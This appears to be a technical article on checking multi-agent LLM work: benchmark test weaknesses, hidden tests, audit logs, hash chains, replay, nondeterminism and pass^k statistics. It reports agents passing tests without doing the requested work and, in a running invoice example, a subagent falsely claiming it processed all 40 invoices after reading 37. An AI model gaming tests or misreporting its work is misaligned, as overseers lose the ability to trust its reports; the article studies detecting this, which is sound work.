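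The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. All of the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

In one task, the code had to pass a database password to another program, which accepted only text. The original test used only a text password. Twenty-five patches passed that test but would have failed with a password stored as a number.

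The 19.8% is the share of accepted patches that were apparently wrong, not the false-accept rate *a*, which is the share of wrong patches that were accepted. For the top agent, *a* was much higher, at about 44%, if the stronger tests are right and the original tests rejected no correct patches. Under those assumptions, 37.8% of the agent's tasks ended without a correct patch. In 16.6% of all its tasks, the original tests accepted a patch that the stronger tests rejected, and dividing 16.6 by 37.8 gives the 44%.

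Stronger tests can also reject good work. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' own solution. They corrected or removed those requirements before calculating the results above. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the figure of 53 out of 500 counts tasks and doesn't show how many correct patches the tests rejected.

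An earlier audit, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), found another weakness in the benchmark, which runs only the test files that the developers changed for their own fix and so can miss damage elsewhere. According to Wu and colleagues, running all the developers' tests exposed 68 faulty patches among 877 that had passed. Another 215 behaved differently from the developers' fix on some generated input, though a different result isn't always wrong. The audit's researchers examined 77 suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51.

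Some benchmark tests are too strict. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked for requirements missing from the problem report. Because OpenAI chose tasks that the model had struggled with, the audit can't show how common these faults are across the benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a revision of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, that changed 102 of its 731 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

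### Tests the worker can't see or edit

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the requested work. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents passed tests with a throwaway demo and left the requested software library unused or missing. Blocking edits to a test stops a worker from weakening it. Hiding the test also makes it harder to write a solution that works only for the tested cases.

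Tests that an agent writes for itself provide much less evidence. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests passed only 52.7% of the time. Within the same task stages, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's last test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed, so the agents' tests barely predicted the hidden test results.

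Even good visible tests miss some errors. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that 5.6% to 18.8% of programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones. In one set of 55 cases, every program passed the visible tests, so the agent revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests. Allowing more retries couldn't have helped because the agent had no sign that anything was wrong.

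A worker can still pass a hidden test with a wrong fix if it keeps receiving the test's results. Ahmed and colleagues hid the generated test from Claude during retries and returned only a pass or fail and some debugging information. Of the 18 fixes that eventually passed, 13 were wrong. Without the debugging information, 8 of the 14 passing fixes were wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a test as unseen only if the worker receives neither its contents nor its results before submitting the final version.

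This creates a conflict, because detailed feedback helps a worker repair its mistakes. A harness can use one set of tests for feedback and keep another for the final decision. If the work fails the final tests and the worker is told why, those tests become feedback tests, and the next attempt needs new final tests. The task should still state every requirement, so that the hidden tests don't reject good work for breaking an unstated rule.

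## What to log in a multi-agent run

When a gate accepts wrong work, someone has to find out later what went wrong, and the agents' own accounts may be false. A good log lets someone who didn't watch the run establish what each agent did without relying on those accounts.

| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and prompt version | Which worker did this, under what instructions? |
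| Every model request and response | What information did the model have when it made a claim? |
| Every tool call and its result | Did the agent open the file? |
| Messages between agents | Where did a wrong number come from? |
| Changes to files and databases | What did the agent alter? |
| Checker verdicts, with the version checked | Did anything test the work that went forward? |
| Times | Did the check run before or after the last edit? |
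| The task that caused each action | Which assignment was the agent carrying out? |

The log should contain each tool result as the model received it. A harness may cut off a long output, and a log of the full output would then make it look as if the model had read lines it never received.

*Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that captures much of this. Every model call passes through a gateway, a program between the agent and the model. The gateway stores the full messages, tool definitions and calls, settings, token counts, times and a session identifier. The researchers released 10,056 sessions recorded this way, containing 241,674 model calls.

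A gateway misses anything that doesn't pass through it. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from a company that sells such a gateway, gives local planning, retrieval and tool work as examples. For instance, a gateway records the text a tool returned to the model but not whether a file on disk changed, so the harness has to log file changes itself.

### Finding the three unread invoices

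Here is a shortened log of the invoice job, with the 37 reads grouped into three rows:

| Entry | Time | Task | Who acted | What the harness recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:30:02 | 1 | Orchestrator | Assigned task 1 to A, with files 01 to 40 as inputs |
| 2–16 | 3:30:09 | 1 | A | Read files 01 to 15 |
| 17–31 | 3:31:14 | 1 | A | Read files 16 to 30 |
| 32–38 | 3:32:20 | 1 | A | Read files 31 to 37 |
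| 39 | 3:33:05 | 1 | A | Wrote the totals table, 37 rows |
| 40 | 3:33:11 | 1 | A | Sent the message "Extracted the totals of all 40 invoices" |
| 41 | 3:33:15 | 2 | Orchestrator | Assigned task 2 to B, with the totals table as input |

Entry 1 lists 40 files and entries 2 to 38 cover 37 of them, so A never opened files 38, 39 and 40. The log also has no checker verdict between A's message and the start of task 2, so the orchestrator accepted the table without checking it.

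This reasoning depends on missing entries, so it works only if the log is complete. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project for monitoring software, points out in a blog post that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Numbering the entries helps because a lost entry then leaves a gap in the numbers. The log also has to cover every way of opening a file. A single shell command could print every file in the folder without naming any invoice, so Smyth and colleagues searched the tool results for lines unique to each file.

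### Harness records and agent notes

The harness wrote all the entries above, including entry 40, which accurately records a false message from A. The entry is good evidence that A sent the message, but it is no evidence that the message is true.

Agents also write records, such as progress files, to-do lists and descriptions of code changes. Like completion reports, these are the agents' own claims, even when they have timestamps and sit in a folder called "logs". An agent that miscounts its files will write the wrong count in its notes too. The harness should therefore label each entry with its writer, and agents should not be able to edit the harness's log. Their notes are still worth keeping because they may explain why an agent chose an action, which a list of tool calls doesn't.

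### Subagent sessions stored separately

Claude Code stores subagent transcripts separately, so someone who saves only the main session's file gets just the assignment and the subagent's final message. In the invoice job, that would keep A's false report but lose the record of all 37 reads. A transcript can also be lost if the subagent runs on another machine, or if a cleanup program deletes its folder before anyone saves it.

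To prevent this, the harness can write the subagent's session identifier into the orchestrator's log when it starts the subagent. A program that archives the run can then follow every identifier, copy the matching sessions and report any it can't find.

If a log doesn't record which agent started which, someone has to infer it. The traces from Gretz and colleagues lack this information, so their software works out how the calls depend on one another from content and timing. If a request contains a message that matches an earlier model output, the software links the two. Otherwise it links the request to the closest earlier call that had already ended. This is suitable for testing how much load a server can handle, which is the researchers' purpose, but it is weaker evidence of which agent did what, because two subagents could both have written "Done".

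### Spans and OpenTelemetry

Monitoring tools usually record these links as spans. A span is a record of one operation, with a start time, an end time and its own identifier. It also holds the identifier of its parent, the operation that caused it. All the spans from one job share a trace identifier, so a program can collect them from different machines and rebuild the tree:

```
invoke_agent orchestrator
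├── invoke_agent A
│   ├── execute_tool read_file      (37 spans)
│   └── execute_tool write_table
├── invoke_agent B
│   └── execute_tool load_ledger
└── invoke_agent C
```

The operation names come from OpenTelemetry, which publishes naming conventions for operations and their details. Shared names let one program read logs from several agent frameworks. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded. Wang adds that the conventions define an event for evaluation results, which could hold a checker's verdict. OpenTelemetry defines only the format, so something else has to do the checking.

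The conventions are still changing. In May, Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that version 1.41.0 had made the tool's name a required part of tool-call span names, which can break programs that search for the old names. In June, it reported that version 1.42.0 had moved all the generative AI conventions to a separate repository. According to Wang, that repository still had the status "Development" on August 21, 2026, and had no official release. A team that uses the conventions should therefore record which version its logs follow.

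A standard span also doesn't reveal a false completion by itself. It records an error type if an operation fails, but no operation failed in A's run. A monitoring screen that highlights errors would show nothing wrong, even though the spans show that reads are missing.

### Append-only and hash-chained logs

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a mistake. An append-only log accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. A hash chain adds a way to detect changes if someone gets around that restriction:

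1. The harness computes a hash, a short code that depends on its input, from entry 1 and a fixed starting value.
2. For each later entry *eᵢ*, it computes *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *eᵢ*). Here *H* is the hash function, *hᵢ*₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ means that the two are joined.
3. It stores each hash beside its entry.
4. At intervals, it sends the latest hash to a place that neither the agents nor the log's owner can change.
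5. An auditor recomputes the chain from the start and compares the result with the outside copy.

Suppose someone changes entry 39 from "37 rows" to "40 rows". Its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash computed from it. The person could make the file consistent again by recomputing every hash from entry 39 onward, but the result would differ from the outside copy. Without that copy, the chain doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite the whole file. It also can't protect entries added after the last copy was made.

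A successful audit proves that nobody has altered the entries since the harness sent the hash, but not that the entries were true or complete. The chain protects A's false message in entry 40 as well as it protects the reads, and an action the harness never recorded leaves no break in the chain.

### Storage, private data and secrets

Full logs grow quickly because a harness usually resends the whole conversation with every model call. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the final conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the 100 requests together contain about 5 million. Storing each new message once and recording which messages each request contained avoids most of this duplication. The log must also record any compaction, or nobody can reconstruct what the model received afterwards.

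Prompts and tool results often contain private data. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of OpenTelemetry's conventions, requires any software that captures prompts and responses to let users turn off the capture, partly because of privacy and data size. Under the agent conventions, messages are not recorded unless someone opts in. Gretz and colleagues recorded benchmark runs and left production traffic for later work, because capturing its full content generally requires users' consent.

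A log without message content can still be useful. File names, row counts and times are enough to find the three invoices A didn't read, but finding a row where A copied the subtotal instead of the total requires the invoice itself or a saved copy.

Passwords and access keys need more care, because one secret can end up in many entries. If an agent opens a settings file that contains a password, the password appears in the tool result and in every later request that includes that result. The harness can replace known secrets before it writes to the log and note that it did so. Letting the tool log in by itself is safer still, because the password then never reaches the model.

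Deleting private data conflicts with keeping an unchangeable log. One solution is to store the content separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that deleting a customer's invoice leaves the chain intact. But invoice totals are easy to guess, so someone could hash every plausible amount until one matched. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing, and deleting it along with the content, prevents this.

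### Execution lineage: which output came from which inputs

Provenance is the record of which inputs and steps produced an output. If a supplier corrects an invoice after the job is finished, provenance shows which results are out of date. With only a chronological log, someone has to infer which results depended on the invoice.

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose recording the dependencies before the work runs, an approach they call execution lineage. Each step declares its inputs and may use no other step's output. The system gives every execution an identity:

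*k*ᵥ = *h*(*σ*ᵥ, *x*ᵥ, {*k*ᵤ : *u* ∈ pred(*v*)})

Here *σ*ᵥ is the specification of step *v*, *x*ᵥ is a hash of its inputs, and the last term contains the identities of the steps directly before it. If *k*ᵥ is unchanged, the system restores the stored output exactly; otherwise, it reruns the step and every step that depends on it.

| Change to the invoice job | Steps to run again |
|---|---|
| New instructions for the summary | C |
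| A supplier corrects one of the 40 invoices | A, B and C |
| Someone adds an unlisted file to the folder | None |

The test used a memo about whether a health system should expand its telehealth services. It compared three conditions, each run three times with GPT-5.2. An ordinary agent loop received the old memo and the current source material. A second loop also received a description of what had changed. The execution-lineage system received the change, the dependency graph and a plan for what to recompute.

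In one experiment, the change concerned staff recruitment, which the memo didn't depend on, so the correct response was to leave the memo alone. In the other, someone edited the criteria behind the recommendation so that the expansion had to be budget-neutral in its first year and include controls on use.

| Result | Loop | Loop told of the change | Execution lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change: memo left exactly as it was | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
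| Irrelevant change: recruitment material entered the memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Irrelevant change: average time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Relevant change: memo reflects it | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Relevant change: memo agrees with the working documents (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Relevant change: average time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

The loop rewrote the memo even when it was told what had changed. But the comparison favors execution lineage, because only that system received the graph and the plan, which make leaving the memo alone almost automatic. Both authors work for ThruWire, and the test covers one subject and one model. They acknowledge that a loop with better tracking might narrow the gap, and that a mistake in the graph would reduce the benefit.

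Lineage also records declared inputs, which may differ from what an agent read. A's task declares 40 invoices, so lineage would record its table as the product of all 40. As long as nothing in the task changed, the system would keep restoring the same 37-row table. The log of actual reads is therefore still necessary.

### Locating a fault in a long trace

A program can find A's unread files by comparing two lists. Many failures can't be tested for so simply, so researchers have tried to locate them automatically. They usually start with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs. For each run, annotators marked the decisive error, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

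Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, report that the benchmark's original model judges found this step at most 14% of the time. They compare later methods with their own small statistical model, which makes no language-model calls:

| Method | 126 shorter runs (8.7 steps on average) | 58 longer runs (51.6 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
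| Random step | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 29.5% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer-8B, a model trained for this task | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Cha and colleagues' statistical model | 36.5% | 24.1% |

On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than a rule that always picks the longest step. The statistical model, which had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, got only two more of these 58 runs right than AgenTracer did. The language models are old, so newer judges may do better.

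In *DeFA* (2026), a method that reads the trace step by step located the error exactly in 22% to 27% of the runs, depending on the model, and to within three steps in about 60%. The wider margin is of limited help because three steps on each side covers seven steps, which is most of a typical run in the larger group. The same method identified the responsible agent in 41% to 47% of the runs. An agent usually acts many times, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

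A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This identifies the cause much more clearly than human judgment after the fact, but inserted errors may differ from natural ones. The data can also reveal where the errors are, so *BLADE* (2026) removed that information before testing its method.

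Some failures have more than one reasonable explanation. In the invoice job, A skipped three files and the orchestrator accepted the table without checking it. The earliest-error rule attributes the failure to A, but adding a gate might prevent more failures than replacing A would. *DeFA* notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

A more direct way to find a cause is to remove one event from a recorded run, rerun the rest and see whether the outcome changes. This takes more computation as the number of events grows, so Cha and colleagues built BranchPoint, which predicts before any reruns which events would most affect the outcome. It uses 13 features of each event, such as its position in the flow of messages and signs of disagreement between agents.

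The test covered 163,815 events in 37 families of traces. The score was the share of the most influential events that appeared among the method's five picks. The earlier linear version scored 0.73, and an improved version scored 0.93 on families it hadn't trained on. Random picks scored 0.45.

Most of the traces, however, came from adapted datasets of questions, summaries and short programs, not from working multi-agent systems. The test also assumed that rerunning a trace always gives the same result, which real agents don't guarantee. Who&When's traces contain only chat messages, so the much lower scores there are based on fewer features. BranchPoint is most useful for deciding which events to test first when there is little money for reruns. With a larger budget, rerunning more events was more accurate.

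## Replaying a run and repeating it

A second execution of a recorded run can take all, some or none of its results from the record, depending on the question.

| Operation | What comes from the record | What runs live | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Every model and tool result | Only the ordinary code around them | What happened in this run? |
| Partial replay | Results up to a chosen point | Everything after that point | What would a change there have done? |
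| Rerun | The task and settings | Everything | How often does the system do this? |

In the invoice job, a full replay of subagent A's run returns the same 37 file contents and the same model outputs. The harness writes the same 37 rows, and A again falsely reports that it extracted the totals of all 40 invoices. The replay shows that the record is complete enough to rebuild the run, but it doesn't show that A did the work, so the table still has to pass its acceptance condition.

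Replay makes checks easier to test. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) turns recorded failures into regression tests, which detect the return of an old fault. The software takes some results from the record and runs the remaining steps with new code. A developer could use it to feed A's recorded reads and message to a new gate and confirm that the gate rejects the table. On six recorded failures, the tests failed with the faulty code and passed with code that guarded against the fault or contained only harmless changes. The demonstration was small and used simulated model calls. But a full replay needs no model calls, so it is practical to run one after every code change.

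Products use the word "replay" loosely. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes an agent-run recorder with five replay modes, three of which execute nothing. Its "exact" mode only reports whether a run has a fixed environment and a random seed for every call.

### Why two runs differ

| Source of variation | Example in the invoice job | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model picks a different word at random | The model's output |
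| Server arithmetic | The same request gives a different answer on a busy server | The model's output |
| Model updates | The provider changes the model behind a name | The output and the exact version |
| Tools and data | A supplier corrects an invoice between runs | The tool result or a copy of the file |
| Clocks | A puts today's date in the table | The time that A received |
| Random numbers | A program picks five rows to double-check | The generator's state |
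| Order of parallel agents | Two agents edit the same table | The order of their actions |

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same text, but on most servers it doesn't.

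Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the same request can produce different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. Other users' traffic can therefore slightly change the token probabilities for a request. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is more likely.

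The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new calculations made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

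Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, list LLM-42 and CoRun as later systems that address the same causes through verification and padding. Besides batch size, the number or version of the graphics processors can also change the output, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting, although a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly. Anyone who uses a model on a provider's servers should therefore save its outputs and not count on generating them again.

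Small differences between an agent's runs grow because one token can change the next tool call. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same coding task at temperature zero that matched for the first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

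Setting the temperature to zero delayed such splits but didn't make the agents' scores steadier. It can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Even a perfectly repeatable server would not prevent errors. If A skipped three invoices on such a server, it would skip the same three every time it received the same inputs.

### How SymTrace records and replays a run

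Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built SymTrace, which replays a multi-agent run up to a chosen step and then continues it live:

1. **Log the boundaries.** During the original run, SymTrace intercepts every request to a model or tool and saves the request with its result. The agents otherwise run as usual.
2. **Reconstruct the dependencies.** It links the events in a graph that shows which ones depend on which. It also saves the order in which they occurred, because parallel agents could have acted in several orders.
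3. **Save a replay bundle.** The bundle holds the task, the starting state, the settings, the graph, the order of events, and all the recorded requests and results.
4. **Restart and match.** SymTrace starts the system again from the bundle. Each time an agent makes a request, SymTrace compares its position and content with the record. If they match, it returns the recorded result. If they don't, it stops at the first difference.
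5. **Go live.** At the chosen step, it adds an instruction for the repair and sends the request to the real model. From then on, all model and tool calls are live.

The strict matching in step 4 exposes inputs that the recorder missed. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar system with both a strict and a permissive mode. A step that reads the computer's clock passes permissive replay but fails strict replay, which identifies the event that caused the failure.

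Replaying recorded results doesn't restore changes made outside the system. Suppose a developer replays subagent B's work from the record and then runs subagent C live. B receives the recorded message that the ledger accepted its rows, but no rows enter the ledger this time. If the ledger is back in its starting state, C finds it empty and writes a wrong summary, even though the replay of B matched perfectly. Luan and colleagues therefore require the developer to restore the outside state, or reset it and safely repeat the write, whenever later live steps depend on it. *Proof of Execution* (2026) makes the more general point that a faithful replay is consistent with its recorded context, but the outside world may have changed since.

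*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a program that sits between the agent and the network, saves all the traffic, and replays it with no outside connection. In 250 replays across five workloads, it reproduced every run with full fidelity, and the median step took 98.3% less time. Unlike SymTrace, agrepl doesn't need a separate connection to each agent framework, because it records at the network. But reading the local clock or drawing a random number creates no network traffic, so a network recorder needs another way to control those inputs.

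### Repairing a failure or drawing a new run

When an agent fails and a second attempt succeeds, the developer may have fixed the problem or just been lucky. Luan and colleagues used SymTrace to distinguish the two cases. They ran three multi-agent frameworks on 200 web tasks, such as finding information or changing a page, and kept the 536 runs that failed. Human annotators marked the earliest step in each run where someone could have corrected the error.

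The researchers first tested whether the same failure would recur without any repair. It recurred in 68.0% of attempts when they reran the whole task, and in 80.8% when they replayed the run up to the marked step and continued live from there. The gap would probably be wider for longer jobs. In 71% of the runs, SymTrace could reuse only two or three events before the marked step, and the recurrence rate was about 10 percentage points higher with replay than with a full rerun. With nine or more events, it was about 26 points higher.

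The remaining differences arose after the replay went live. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but refused the new one because of too many requests.

The researchers then compared ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the task | 3 | 6.9% |
| Rerun after the system reviews its failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.7% |
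| Replay, then change a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay, then change the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay, then change a suspicious step, with advice about the symptom | 1 | 20.2% |

In the last method, fixed rules and a judge model looked for signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating an action that couldn't work. The method repaired almost three times as many failures as rerunning, with fewer attempts. Changing a random step did much worse, so replay alone doesn't explain the result. The experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the advice.

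Tasks that had succeeded could also fail when rerun. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A single success after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change worked. This also applies to the 20.2%, because each intervention was tried only once.

Sometimes a rerun produced the right answer without fixing the fault. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the agents couldn't get the weather records from the web pages. In one rerun, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a repair, though the agents still didn't have the records.

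All these runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a judge model decided whether a failure was the same as the original. A manual review of 72 of its judgments found five errors, all of them recurrences that the judge had missed.

### Hidden state in AppWorld replays

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested several standards for how close a replay must be to count as faithful. They used 71 failed runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. They executed the agents' recorded code again without calling a model, twice per run in each of two settings, for a total of 284 attempts.

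The declared settings seed the random-number generator once, at the start, while the other settings reseed it before every interaction. The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched the original in both attempts.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
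| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

Under the strictest standard, the number of matching runs differed by 26 between the two settings, mostly because of logins. AppWorld gives an agent a credential at each login and uses a random number to set the credential's expiry time. When the random number generator was set only once, each login drew a new number and usually produced a new credential, but when it was reset each time, repeated logins could produce the same one. The credentials appeared in the printed output, so a new credential made the text differ from the record. Runs with at most one login matched under both settings. Of the 30 runs with more than one login, 1 matched under the declared settings and 27 with the resets.

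When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text and compared only the databases and test results, the number of runs that differed fell from 26 to 4. In those four, the phone app's records differed, including its password reset codes. One other run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.

The looser standard can miss a difference in credentials that matters if the run continues, even though that difference doesn't change what the agent achieved. One run matched on every check under both settings. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to use a credential from earlier in the run. Under the declared settings, the agent had received 20 different credentials, so logging out canceled only the latest and the earlier one still worked. With the resets, the earlier credential was the same as the latest, so logging out canceled it and AppWorld refused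 the request. The database comparison couldn't reveal this difference because AppWorld kept its list of canceled credentials outside the database.

A full replay that ends where the original run ended may not need this hidden state, but a partial replay that continues with live execution does, because the next action may depend on it.

Matches also fell when Liu and Lu exported the database changes after the benchmark's grader had run, from 68 to 58 with the resets and from 42 to 35 without them. The export had started reading from a different database, although the original was intact. Saving a copy before grading avoids the problem.

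These numbers describe one old version of AppWorld and shouldn't serve as a general rate. A check of 12 runs from another benchmark found no discrepancies.

### Which parts of two runs agree

Two runs can reach the same decision in different ways. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, measured agreement at three levels on invented financial cases. Agents reviewed alerts about suspicious transactions in one task and handled faulty data in the other. The table shows the percentage of 50 cases in which every run agreed.

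| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, faulty data | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Granite 3.3, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A high score in one column doesn't guarantee a high score in another. Claude Sonnet 4 often reached the same decision through different steps, and GPT-OSS sometimes repeated its steps but changed its decision. Granite's perfect scores are misleading because it never called a tool, so its runs had no tool calls to compare.

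One faulty record contained a negative trade price. Claude Sonnet 4's recorded decision was to quarantine it in all three runs, but the agent called a tool to alert a person only in the first. The matching decisions may not show that the agent made the same choice each time, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's reply.

Agreement also depends on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the probability that three independent runs all agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. With eight runs, it falls to about 43%. The GPT-OSS and Claude rows are therefore not directly comparable.

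Mandl and colleagues recommend accepting runs that differ from each other as long as their results meet conditions set beforehand. That is enough for a gate, but an auditor who wants to know whether A opened every file still has to compare the tool calls.

### Success on every run

Pass@*k* and pass^*k* both summarize repeated runs of a task. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds on a task 90% of the time and its runs are independent, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while pass@8 is over 99.99%.

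If the gate is accurate, an orchestrator can retry until it gets a good result, so a high pass@*k* is useful. Without an accurate gate, the user gets whichever result comes first. Pass^*k* then matters more, because it measures how often all *k* runs succeed.

An average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^*k* for a whole benchmark. An agent that succeeds in 90% of all runs has a pass^8 of 43% if it has a 90% chance on every task, but 90% if it always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Researchers therefore have to repeat each task. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *m* runs, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the task's pass^*k* as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A task with four successes in five runs has an estimated pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%. The benchmark's pass^*k* is the average of its tasks'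 estimates.

The table includes results from *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research tasks, from the SWE-bench Verified runs of Bjarnason and colleagues, and from the ThinkingBox runs of Li and colleagues.

| Model | Benchmark | *k* | Pass@*k* | Pass^*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | ThinkingBox | 20 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ThinkingBox | 20 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ORAgentBench | 3 | 43.9% | 13.1% |
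| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The choice of measure can change a ranking. On ThinkingBox, GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average success (58.3%) but second by pass^20 (46.9%). *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports pass^3 scores that were one third to one half of the pass@3 scores.

Newer models' results still vary a lot between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five runs per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by each of five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and treated the first run as the recorded result. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 (38%) were on tasks where the agent's five runs didn't all have the same result. For Fable 5.1, this was true of 21 of 43 passes.

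On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, between 18% and 46% of tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail across repeated runs, depending on the model. Grading the same output five times always gave the same result, so the graders didn't cause the variation. But five runs are a small sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one series of tests, and on 46% in a second series that used 50 of the same tasks.

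### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the 500-task SWE-bench Verified benchmark ten times for each of 12 setups, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The best and worst scores for the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer changes a prompt and the score rises from 31% to 33%, the increase may therefore be random variation between runs.

The number of times to repeat the whole benchmark depends on how much scores vary (the standard deviation *σ*) and on the smallest difference worth detecting (*δ*). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is *n* ≈ 15.7 × (*σ*/*δ*)² for each agent. It gives the same values as the researchers' table:

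| Difference to detect | Steadiest setup (*σ* = 0.7 points) | Typical setup (*σ* = 1.5) | Most variable setup (*σ* = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers are for 500 tasks. A team with 50 similar tasks would see a standard deviation about √10 times as large, or 4.7 points for a typical setup. It would need about 15 repetitions to detect a difference of 5 points.

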